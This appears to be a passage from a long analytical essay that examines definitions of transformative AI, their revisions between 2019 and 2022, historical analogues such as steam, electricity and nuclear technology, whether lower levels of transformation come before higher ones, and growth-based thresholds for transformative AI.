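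The figure starts too late to show the agricultural revolution, one of the top level's two historical analogues. It is also unclear which measures the revolution would have changed. It allowed far larger populations and permanent towns, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. That could still be a radical change in human well-being, since the definition doesn't require an improvement.

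War-making capacity is an awkward second measure. Its greatest rise came in the twentieth century, with bombers, missiles and nuclear warheads. Nuclear weapons therefore radically changed one of the two measures that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot, and they miss the top level only because it also requires breadth. A critic posting on social media as CarwilBJ made a more general objection to charts of this kind, calling war-making capacity and energy use "essentially the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself". An industrial society will always score well on measures of the power of its machines. The objection is weaker for life expectancy and extreme poverty, which Muehlhauser also charted, because people in any period would have cared about them.

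Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list of possible measures includes happiness and social life, the two measures missing from Muehlhauser's chart. There is no historical standard for judging AI's effect on either.

The biggest weakness of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition is that it contains no numerical threshold. It is unclear whether AI would bring about a radical change if it raised the growth of world output from 3% to 6% a year, or if output soared but health and happiness stayed the same. The definition lists things to measure, which is an improvement on Karnofsky's "comparable to", but it still requires a transformation "equivalent to" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that economists could help to define breadth and extremity more objectively.

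### Revolutionary technologies

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws a similar line between the upper two levels, but in a different way. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, and that such technologies usually lead to broad economic, military and political transformations. These tend to unfold gradually and unevenly because of many obstacles. He also thinks AI could be a "revolutionary technology". If it ultimately replaced human labour in most domains, the resulting changes would be unusually profound, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as their closest analogues.

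Garfinkel's two categories correspond roughly to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's upper two levels, and he uses the same historical cases. On his account, though, AI would be revolutionary if it changed who does the work. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* makes a similar division explicitly in terms of production. It treats electric power as a general purpose technology and contrasts it with the rare changes that reorganise civilisation. There have been two such changes, because history has had only three basic modes of production: those of the stone age, the agricultural age and the industrial age.

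A test based on production has an advantage over one based on growth statistics, because people could see whether machines were doing most of the work without first agreeing on how steep a growth curve has to be. It still has borderline cases, since "most domains" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of what people earn. It might also miss radical changes that leave people in their jobs, such as a permanent world dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level could include that dictatorship if it changed measures such as political freedom radically enough. Garfinkel's two categories also have no obvious place for nuclear weapons, which are neither general purpose nor a new way of producing things.

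Not everyone separates the two kinds of technology. Dafoe, in another chapter of the same handbook as Garfinkel's, expects AI to be "the quintessential" general purpose technology. He says the first versions of such technologies can look unimpressive, but their cumulative effect after generations of improvement "can be revolutionary". On this view, the top of the scale may be a stage that successful general purpose technologies eventually reach rather than a separate class.

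Garfinkel uses "revolutionary technology" for the largest kind of technology, but for the economist Carlota Perez it can be something smaller than a revolution. In an article on AI, Perez calls the synthetic materials that spread through every industry from the 1930s "a revolutionary technology" but not "a technological revolution". Plastics, nylon and synthetic rubber replaced natural materials, changed production methods and ruined the economies of several countries that had exported those materials. Synthetics might well reach Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, given how many parts of life they changed.

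It is also unclear what the top level should be applied to. Its definition covers any single "AI technology or application", but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that there is no clear evidence that one technology has ever caused change on that scale. Steam power is the best candidate, and historians disagree about how much change it caused on its own. The production revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with the societies around them. Read strictly, the definition requires one AI system to do what no single invention has clearly done. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may itself be a cluster, because the same underlying methods produce language processing, computer vision and robotics. That is a good reply, but it means the top level may apply to AI as a whole and not to any of its individual applications.

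### How the 2021 examples have held up

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone matched particular kinds of AI to each level, using research up to 2021. They presented the middle level's candidates as examples, not predictions.

The examples given for the lowest level are AI surveillance and autonomous weapons such as drone swarms. Both are reasonable, since governments have continued to install face recognition and cheap drones became central to the war in Ukraine. But human pilots flew most of those drones one at a time for the first years of the war, so the case for drones is stronger than the case for swarms. Neither technology has clearly proved irreversible, though drones come closer because an army that gave them up would be at a severe disadvantage against one that hadn't.

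One of the two examples for the middle level was offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions by trying actions and seeing what happens. This is dangerous in a hospital, so the offline version learns from records of past decisions. The main difficulty is that the system may choose an action that rarely appears in the records, and it has little basis for judging the result. Conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite, deals with this by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. They hoped such methods would automate decisions from start to finish in business, healthcare and robotics.

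Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's other example was large language models, which they expected to let people use computers through ordinary language. This was a much better guess. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within three years hundreds of millions of people were using it every week. They had noted that AI researchers would probably find language models the more plausible of the two examples. Offline reinforcement learning has had far less effect. Reinforcement learning in general did become very important, but largely for training language models, which usually learn from their own new attempts and not just from old records.

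Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone imagined radically transformative AI as systems that could do most economically relevant tasks, either as one human-level intelligence or as many separate services. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, had used a similar standard for transformative AI in general, which was replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that radically transformative systems might combine a language interface with a powerful decision-making engine, and that developers would improve them step by step with people still involved. Today's AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and then plan and carry out long tasks, look a lot like this. But AI has not yet replaced people in most jobs, which would make the change radical.

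### AI in mathematical research

Mathematics is a good test of the definitions because AI's abilities there are no longer in much doubt. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The test is whether the definitions make clear which level that puts them on.

The change is probably practically irreversible, meaning that mathematicians couldn't realistically go back to working without AI. A journal could refuse papers that relied on it, but it would have trouble detecting them, and anyone who obeyed the rule would be at a disadvantage. As with nuclear weapons, everyone now knows what is possible. A worldwide ban on powerful AI systems might reverse the change, but mathematicians alone couldn't impose one.

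The change is also extreme within mathematics. If a machine can settle in days a question that has occupied people for their whole careers, the pace of the subject and which skills are valuable in it have changed greatly. But the lowest level doesn't require extreme change, so this doesn't raise the grade. AI in mathematics is another case of narrow but extreme change, and the classification doesn't record how extreme it is.

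Whether AI in mathematics reaches the lowest level depends on what counts as a domain. If mathematical research counts, AI reaches that level, because the change is mainly in one domain and probably can't be undone. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of domains are warfare and education, which affect nearly everybody, while only a small number of specialists do research mathematics. A domain closer in size to their examples might be science. It is much less clear that science as a whole has changed irreversibly, because mathematics is only one part of it and biologists still have to wait for cells to grow. If a domain could be as small as number theory, the lowest level would be very easy to reach. The definition allows all of these choices because it doesn't say how large a domain must be.

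However the domain is defined, AI's achievements in mathematics so far are narrowly transformative at most. Solving old problems in mathematics has not by itself changed most important aspects of life, and it would hardly show up in productivity figures, because theorems are rarely sold. Nor has it radically changed health, income or any of the other measures used for the radically transformative level.

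Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI could become radically transformative if it automated "substantive parts of the scientific process" and sped up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up the economy. Mathematics is arguably one of those parts, and engineering, physics and computing all depend on it. It is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof in full without running an experiment. Success in mathematics is some evidence that AI can do original research, but weaker evidence that it can speed up fields that depend on laboratories and clinical trials.

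The grade also depends on whether one is judging the application or the technology behind it, and the definitions allow either. Proving theorems is a narrow application, but the language models that do it can also write software, draft contracts and teach. The application would be on the lowest level if mathematics counts as a domain, while the models could be on the middle level or higher.

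## How the definitions changed between 2019 and 2022

The classification of nuclear energy also depends on whether one judges an application or the technology behind it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone moved nuclear energy to a different category while revising their paper. They posted versions online in November 2019, September 2020 and October 2021, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2022.

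| Version | Levels | Dimensions | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Transformative and radically transformative | Generality, fundamentality and extremity | Nuclear power is a general purpose technology, like electricity |
| September 2020 | Adds narrowly transformative | Drops fundamentality | No longer a general purpose technology; nuclear weapons illustrate the narrow level |
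| October 2021 | The same three, but reversing trends thought irreversible now also counts towards the top level | No change | No change |

Generality is roughly what the final version calls breadth.

The 2021 addition gave AI a second way to reach the top level. Suppose AI changed daily life about as much as electricity did and also ended the long fall in birth rates in rich countries. If people had thought that fall practically irreversible, this AI would meet the new condition even if incomes and health kept improving at their usual pace. The new condition seems easier to meet than the comparison with the industrial revolution, which the definition keeps.

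### Fundamentality

On a natural reading, fundamentality means how deep a change goes. Email and reliable contraception both spread widely, for example, but contraception made the deeper change because it affected whether and when people had children, not just how office workers sent each other messages.

There is a good case for dropping depth as a dimension. It overlaps heavily with extremity, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions score highly on both. It is also harder to measure because it has no units, whereas economists can argue about extremity using figures for income or life expectancy.

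Still, fundamentality might have helped with two problems in the final definitions. First, the narrow level has no minimum size, and a test of depth would probably have excluded the clumsy hospital notes. Second, some deep changes might hardly show up in statistics. Suppose people let AI systems choose their jobs, homes and partners, and the choices turned out about as well as the ones people make now. Income and health would barely change, yet people would have given up something central to how they live. This could reach the middle level, but it would be hard to show with the usual measures that it reached the top one.

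### The reclassification of nuclear technology

Other writers had also called nuclear power a general purpose technology. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, listed six such technologies that owed much to American military spending: nuclear power, aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He said all six had a pervasive effect on productivity in American industry.

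Ruttan's own history of nuclear power makes this hard to accept. By the mid-1960s American manufacturers had settled on two reactor designs. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s the industry seemed ready to expand rapidly, but worries about safety, health and the environment stopped the expansion by the end of the decade. Power companies had done little nuclear research themselves because, he writes, they "assumed that a nuclear reactor was just another way to boil water".

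Nuclear power fails one of the criteria that economists now use to define a general purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, lists six characteristics of such a technology, one of which is that it has no close substitutes. Electricity has all six, but nuclear power lacks this one because coal, gas and falling water can also drive a generator, and a factory can use electricity from any of these sources.

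The 2020 version therefore seems to have corrected a mistake. The line is less clear for other technologies, though. In *Engines of Power*, a study of how general purpose technologies affect armed forces, Ding and Dafoe (2021) treat nuclear weapons as relatively narrow and electricity as the standard example of a general purpose technology. They concede that the boundary is "somewhat fuzzy", giving aircraft as an example. Ruttan counted aircraft as general purpose, but Ding and Dafoe exclude them because aircraft engines have too few kinds of use.

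This disagreement arises partly because "widely used" can mean doing many different jobs or doing one job in many industries. Ding and Dafoe illustrate the difference with the screw, which fastens things together almost everywhere but does little else. They require both kinds of breadth. Bekar and colleagues prefer a definition that accepts a single use if it spreads through most of the economy, so they include the aeroplane, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level requires change to most important aspects of life, which a technology with only one kind of use could bring about. The sailing ship, for example, did one job, but it made regular trade across the oceans possible, and with it colonial empires and the Atlantic slave trade.

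The answer also depends on how one describes the technology. "Nuclear weapons" are clearly narrow in their uses, and "nuclear power" generates electricity. "Nuclear technology" covers both, as well as submarine engines, cancer treatment and radiocarbon dating, so it looks much more general. Bekar and colleagues argue that a general purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, not any one machine, which would favour the broader description. Nuclear technology may therefore have fallen down the scale partly because the example switched from power to weapons.

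The definitions of November 2019 had only two levels, with electricity as the model for the lower one, so nuclear technology, which had permanently changed war but little else, had no obvious place. The narrow level, added in September 2020, gave it one. The name "transformative AI" therefore moved from the lower of two levels to the middle of three, where it has stayed. An AI system with effects like those of nuclear technology could have counted as transformative in 2019 but only as narrowly transformative a year later.

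Bekar and colleagues answer complaints about fuzzy boundaries by pointing out that economists usefully distinguish monopolies, oligopolies and competitive markets, even though no exact number of firms separates an oligopoly from a competitive market. Likewise, they say, some technologies will always be almost but not quite general purpose. This reply is right and deals well with aircraft, but it works less well for nuclear power, which the 2019 version gave as an example of the category. Examples are supposed to be easy cases, so if one can turn out to belong elsewhere, people should be wary of classifying a new technology by its resemblance to another.

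### From "leads to" to "potential"

The 2019 definitions covered AI that "leads to" a given level of change, but the final ones cover AI with the "potential" to do so. Gruetzemacher was already using the new wording in July 2020, when the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (also the title of the 2019 survey), described its subject as AI with "great potential for societal transformation".

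Under the old wording, as with Convergence Analysis's "causes", nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until the change has happened. A definition based on potential lets researchers classify a system while governments can still prepare for it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone emphasize potential because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will do to society.

But the definitions don't specify how likely the change has to be. Suppose forecasters give a new AI system these chances:

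| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| No practically irreversible change | 12% |
| Irreversible change mainly in one domain | 60% |
| Irreversible change to most of life, but not extreme | 25% |
| Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 3% |

The forecasters agree about the system, but its level depends on what "potential" means. If it means a chance of at least 50%, the system is narrowly transformative. If it means at least 10%, the system is also transformative, because the last two rows together give a 28% chance of change to most of life. If any real chance is enough, the system belongs to all three levels.

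The weakest version of this test applies the label to nearly everything, so it can't help a regulator decide which systems to deal with first. A cautious regulator might still want it, since a 3% chance of another industrial revolution deserves attention. But reporting the chances themselves, or at least setting a minimum chance, would be more useful.

It is also unclear *when* a system must have the potential. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no definite moment of change in between. Under a definition based on potential, someone could argue that the 1950 computer already qualified because it led to the later ones, or that it did not because the machines of 1950 could never have transformed society without decades of further invention. The same dispute can arise over any AI model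 that will soon have a better successor.

Bekar and colleagues write that "having potential is not enough" to make something a general purpose technology. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right characteristics, but they don't count because engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use electricity, a general purpose technology that succeeded, as a model for AI, which may or may not succeed. They place AI on their scale based on what it might do, rather than on its history as they do with electricity.

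Nuclear power's level depends on whether technologies are classified by their potential or their effects. In December 1953 President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech committed the United States to a much more active part in developing commercial nuclear power. An observer at the time could reasonably have thought that cheap nuclear energy might change most of life, so its potential in 1953 arguably put nuclear power at the middle level. It looks narrower now because people know what happened next. The two revisions therefore conflict. Moving nuclear technology down makes sense if effects are what count, but under the new wording potential is enough.

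### The arrival of electricity

Electricity, the standard example of the middle level, shows how far apart the dates can be. Ding and Dafoe place its emergence as a general purpose technology in the 1870s and 1880s, citing the electric dynamo of 1871 and the steam turbine generator of 1884. Ruttan dates Thomas Edison's first commercially successful system to 1878, though Edison's Pearl Street power station in New York did not open until 1882. By the mid-1880s, electricity clearly had the potential to change most of life.

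The economic effects came much later. Ruttan writes that electric power in factories had no measurable effect on productivity growth until well into the twentieth century. He attributes nearly half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s to the electric utility industry. The two dates are about forty years apart.

Much of the delay came from the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order workers used them, without having to keep the ones that used the most power close to the shaft. That required new machine tools and often a new building, so it took decades.

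The later date also varies between countries. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. If transformation means that the effects have arrived, electricity transformed Britain well before it transformed Russia.

Some economists doubt that electricity brought the expected productivity gains at all. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no generalised boost to productivity from the spread of electric power in the early twentieth century. In the final definitions, a pervasive rise in productivity is the main sign of the middle level. If Ristuccia and Solomou are right, electricity, the best-known example of that level, did not clearly show this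 sign when economists would most expect it, though it might still have changed most of life.

A technology could also be considered transformative from a date between when it has the potential to transform society and when its effect appears. For steam, the date could be 1769, when James Watt patented his improved engine, Muehlhauser's 1810, when the eventual impact may have been nearly guaranteed, or some time after 1830, when the effect on British growth became noticeable. The middle date is probably the most useful for policy, because it marks the end of the period in which people could have prevented the change. It is also the hardest to identify, even two centuries later.

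The same gap could arise for AI. Under the final definitions, someone who thinks that today's language models could eventually change most of life should say that transformative AI has already arrived, while someone who waits for the effects might expect it in the 2040s. The two could agree about what the models can do and how fast companies will adopt them, and still give dates twenty years apart.

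Bekar and colleagues avoid choosing between a technology's potential and its effects by looking at how it is used at a given time. They propose imagining that electricity disappeared and people turned to the next best alternative. Semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope. The number of technologies that would be lost is a rough measure of how general purpose electricity has become. Researchers could repeat this exercise for AI each year. The results would rest on evidence they could collect now, though they could not be used to predict what AI will eventually do.

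### Revising a classification

New classifications are normally revised, and economists who study general purpose technologies have revised theirs too. In a 2005 book, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar stressed the invention of the practical dynamo in 1867. Bekar and colleagues later admitted that this seemed to give too much weight to one invention and one date, and described electricity as a bundle of technologies that developed together. Researchers still disagree about how many general purpose technologies there have been since the industrial revolution began. Some count only two or three, while others think there are several in every period.

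Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer their levels as a way to improve conversations about AI among researchers and policymakers, and they expect judgements about which developments lead to which level to be subjective and uncertain. Even without an exact boundary between levels, someone who says "I mean change like electricity's, not like the industrial revolution's" clears up a common misunderstanding.

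This defence works better for the vague boundaries than for the changes of meaning. People can talk usefully about tall buildings without agreeing on a minimum height, but they will misunderstand each other if one means buildings that are tall and the other means buildings that could be made taller. The move from "leads to" to "potential" changed the meaning in that way, while the term "transformative AI" stayed the same.

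## Whether lower levels of transformation come before higher ones

Radically transformative AI has to meet all the criteria for transformative AI, but this doesn't mean that society will go through the transformative level first. Someone who wins £10 million in a lottery may never have had just £1 million. Similarly, AI could have little effect on most people's lives until it changed them as much as the industrial revolution did. The definitions allow this, but whether it will happen is a question for forecasters.

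A forecast of which level comes first has to be about AI's actual effects. Under the final wording, a system with the potential for radical change belongs to both upper levels as soon as it exists, so neither level comes first. To be useful, the forecast also has to include how long the middle level would last. Governments could learn a lot if it lasted thirty years, but if it lasted six months, it would end before most statistics offices had measured its effects.

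### The four shifts

In the November 2019 version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named four ways radically transformative AI could arrive. In a "radical shift", it would arrive without a lower level of transformation coming first as a warning. They thought this very unlikely, because transformative technologies had always come first before.

The other possibilities were rapid, accelerated and incremental shifts. The names suggest different speeds, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone barely defined the terms. For example, if the middle level lasted five years, it is unclear whether the shift would count as rapid or accelerated.

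They argue from history that a single critical technology seems to have driven each production revolution, at least initially. This was domesticated plants for the agricultural revolution and steam power for the industrial revolution. But a technology can also stay at the lowest level. Nuclear weapons have not led to any broader transformation, at least not directly.

### What two revolutions can show

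A critical technology can exist before a revolution without having middle-level effects first, and steam is a good example. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that by 1830, about sixty years after James Watt's patent, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital and had just caught up with water as a source of power. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services hardly used any.

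Steam's contribution to growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. By then Britain had built its main railway lines, and high-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal per horsepower as Watt's. Crafts also reports that inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for power sources other than steam.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the industrial revolution in Britain from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. On that dating, steam began to change most of life only near the end of the revolution. They also count the long growth that followed as part of the revolution, and steam's broad effects came before most of that growth. So the industrial revolution fits the claim that lower levels of transformation come before higher ones only if it includes the later growth.

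The agricultural revolution is harder to judge. According to *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication*, people in the Levant used wild cereals long before they depended on farmed crops, which looks like an intermediate stage. But Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Plant Coevolution*, describe a continuing dispute about whether domestication was slow or fast, and *When half is more than the whole* cites researchers who concluded from experiments that people could have domesticated einkorn wheat within 20 to 200 years. If the slow account is right, the intermediate stage lasted for so many generations that nobody could have recognised it as a warning.

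Even if both revolutions fitted the pattern perfectly, two cases would not justify "very unlikely". Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Two successes out of two then become three out of four, which leaves a 25% chance that the next case will break the pattern.

There may be more than two cases, since *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. If all eleven and the industrial revolution fitted the pattern, the chance of an exception would fall to about 7%. But archaeologists would first have to show that the regions did fit, and the rule assumes that AI resembles the earlier cases.

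One statistical test counts against the pattern. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling the arrival of advanced AI a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past output. The industrial revolution met this condition. The only exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years although every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000, and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. The agricultural revolution therefore seems to have arrived abruptly by the standards of its time, although estimates of output in 10,000 BC are little more than guesses.

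The final version of the paper drops the judgement that a radical shift is very unlikely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead call the order of the levels "underexplored" and accept that a technical advance could bring radical change without warning. They recommend preparing for various scenarios, and the record is too short to support more than that.

### One technology or a cluster

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that a critical technology may have started each production revolution, but that a cluster of technologies completed it. This is a better reason to expect a middle level than the number of cases is, because the technologies in a cluster usually arrive at different times, since people have to invent each one separately. Cotton mills, efficient engines and railways spread over about a century, so some affected Britain long before it had the others.

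With AI, a warning before higher levels of transformation may be less likely if, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest, AI is itself a cluster of technologies built on shared methods. If one improvement to those methods makes every technology in the cluster better at once, the technologies could arrive close together.

AI capabilities have so far arrived at different times. AI systems could write good essays and software well before robots could reliably clean a kitchen, because robots also need hardware and data about the physical world. These gaps make a middle level of transformation more likely, unless AI research speeds up so much that the gaps close.

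### The case that automated research could skip the middle level

New technologies change society slowly because people need time to adopt them. Suppose today's AI would take fifteen years to change most of life, but AI systems took over AI research and within three years produced successors that could do nearly all human work. The successors would arrive before AI had become transformative, the middle level.

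Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, think companies may automate AI research before most other work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they give three reasons: the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own work best. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

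An intelligence explosion, in their sense, would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Better AI researchers would produce better AI, which would do still more research. Whether this process speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles once. After full automation, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of the workforce therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates.

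Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The public might see little of this beforehand, because companies use their newest systems internally first. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly argues that very strange changes could come before mass unemployment is possible.

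### The case that broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, so companies will earn more by automating ordinary work. They also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks done by medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone. They expect AI to have taken over many routine jobs by the time it can handle toxic samples and run long projects. The early effects would then be "diffuse and salient", with several waves of job losses before any explosive growth, so the middle of the three levels would come first.

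The argument about tasks is weakest for AI research, the occupation that matters most here, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers and don't handle toxic samples. Events since 2025 have also gone against the predicted order. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

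Erdil and Barnett's argument about computing power is stronger. Researchers need to run experiments as well as have ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting. If labour and computing power substitute for each other in AI research as poorly as labour and machinery do in American manufacturing, the explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Nobody has a good estimate of how well they substitute in AI research. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing power mixed, and note that a single training run can take three months or more.

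Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how close AI research was to accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × effect of better algorithms on ability

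They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

On these figures, the acceleration had not begun, and engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But the threshold would fall to about 8% if the return to research were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite. The two estimates may not measure research effort in the same way, however. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

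### A narrow acceleration or a short middle level

Cunningham and colleagues show how an intelligence explosion, which is a change in AI's abilities, could happen without a radical transformation of society. Their model separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so AI could keep getting better at optimising code while the rest of the economy changed slowly. They think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow, and expect it mainly in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as software and mathematics.

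In that case AI might stay on the lowest level for years despite major progress, or it could go straight from the lowest level to the highest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers how to learn new tasks from very little data, which would quickly make it useful everywhere. The warning would have come from mathematics and programming, where few governments look for signs of another industrial revolution.

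Even very capable AI would need time to change the physical world. Chan and colleagues mention experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation as possible causes of delay. Such delays make a short period at the middle level more plausible than skipping it.

A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how short it could be. It supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures look like this:

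| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output doubles in the final year. It almost doubles over the previous four years, and would more than double if human output grew a little too, so this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. But growth looks ordinary in year 1, and AI produces only a tenth of all output in year 2. The middle level would last only two or three years.

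Slow adoption could make the lower levels of transformation even harder to see. A report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy measures the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. If employers took longer than that to adopt the earlier systems, the later ones would arrive before the economy had changed much.

### Preparing for either order

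If the middle level comes first and lasts for decades, governments can treat its effects as a warning and improve their laws as they go. Voters would probably push them to do so. Erdil and Barnett expect public opinion to change profoundly once AI has displaced workers on a large scale, well before any explosive growth.

However, the warning would not be very reliable. Electricity and the internal combustion engine both reached the middle level, and neither led to another production revolution. A government that took every change of that size as a sign that radical transformation was coming would have raised several false alarms since 1870.

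If automated research could skip or shorten the middle level, governments would need other evidence, most of which is inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and what has gone wrong with the systems they use internally. They also want emergency plans made in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. These measures would be worth having even if the middle level lasted a long time, because the burden they impose is small compared with the harm of being caught unprepared.

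Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted researchers to pay more attention to the middle level itself. They called its possible arrival "the most neglected topic" in an earlier draft and "a particularly neglected topic" in the final version. They thought that AI could reach the middle level within a decade and that no country was ready.

How much this neglect matters depends partly on the order of the levels. Research on the middle level is most valuable if that level lasts a long time or if AI never goes beyond it, and less valuable if it lasts only two years. The claim that the middle level is neglected was also easier to defend in 2019 than it is now, because economists have since begun to ask thousands of firms how AI affects their productivity and employment. The firms' answers are the kind of evidence that would show whether AI had reached the middle level.

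## Levels defined by economic growth and by the share of work automated

Surveys of firms can show whether AI is raising productivity, but they can't determine how large a rise would be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use historical analogies to decide this. Others have set numerical thresholds, either for how fast the economy grows or for how much of people's work AI can do.

### Thresholds for growth

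*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI is transformative if it makes this productivity grow at least 3 to 5 times as fast as its historical average. AI might do so by making radically new products possible, making cognitive labour much more abundant or creating new kinds of organisation.

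Productivity is a natural measure because, as Syverson points out in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, its growth limits how fast living standards can rise in the long run. Total factor productivity is narrower than labour productivity, which is output per hour. RAND, a research organisation, splits growth in labour productivity into better workers, more capital per worker and total factor productivity. If a firm buys each employee a second machine, output per hour may rise even though the firm has not learned to do anything better.

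An older threshold is based on output growth. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft of the same agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), cites an Open Philanthropy report for the idea that transformative AI would make real output grow by at least 30% a year, about ten times the average rate since industrialisation.

Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. Anything that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in

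ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What grows at about this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | American total factor productivity in recent years |
| 3% | 23 years | World output; also total factor productivity at the low end of the 2025 threshold |
| 5% | 14 years | Total factor productivity at the high end of the 2025 threshold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Output at the older threshold |

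An economy growing 30% a year would be about 14 times larger after ten years. At 3% a year, the same increase would take 89 years.

The two thresholds are somewhat closer than the table suggests, because productivity growth also encourages investment. In standard growth models, the long-run growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, total factor productivity growth of 3% to 5% would raise output per worker by 5% to 8% a year. That would be exceptionally fast for a rich country, but far below 30%.

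The 2025 threshold seems to lie between Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's upper two levels. Computers are a general purpose technology, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States. If the starting rate was about 1%, a threefold increase required a boost of about 2 percentage points, roughly three times as large. The 30% threshold fits the top level better, because the industrial revolution eventually raised the growth of world output from a small fraction of 1% a year to about 3%, an acceleration of at least tenfold.

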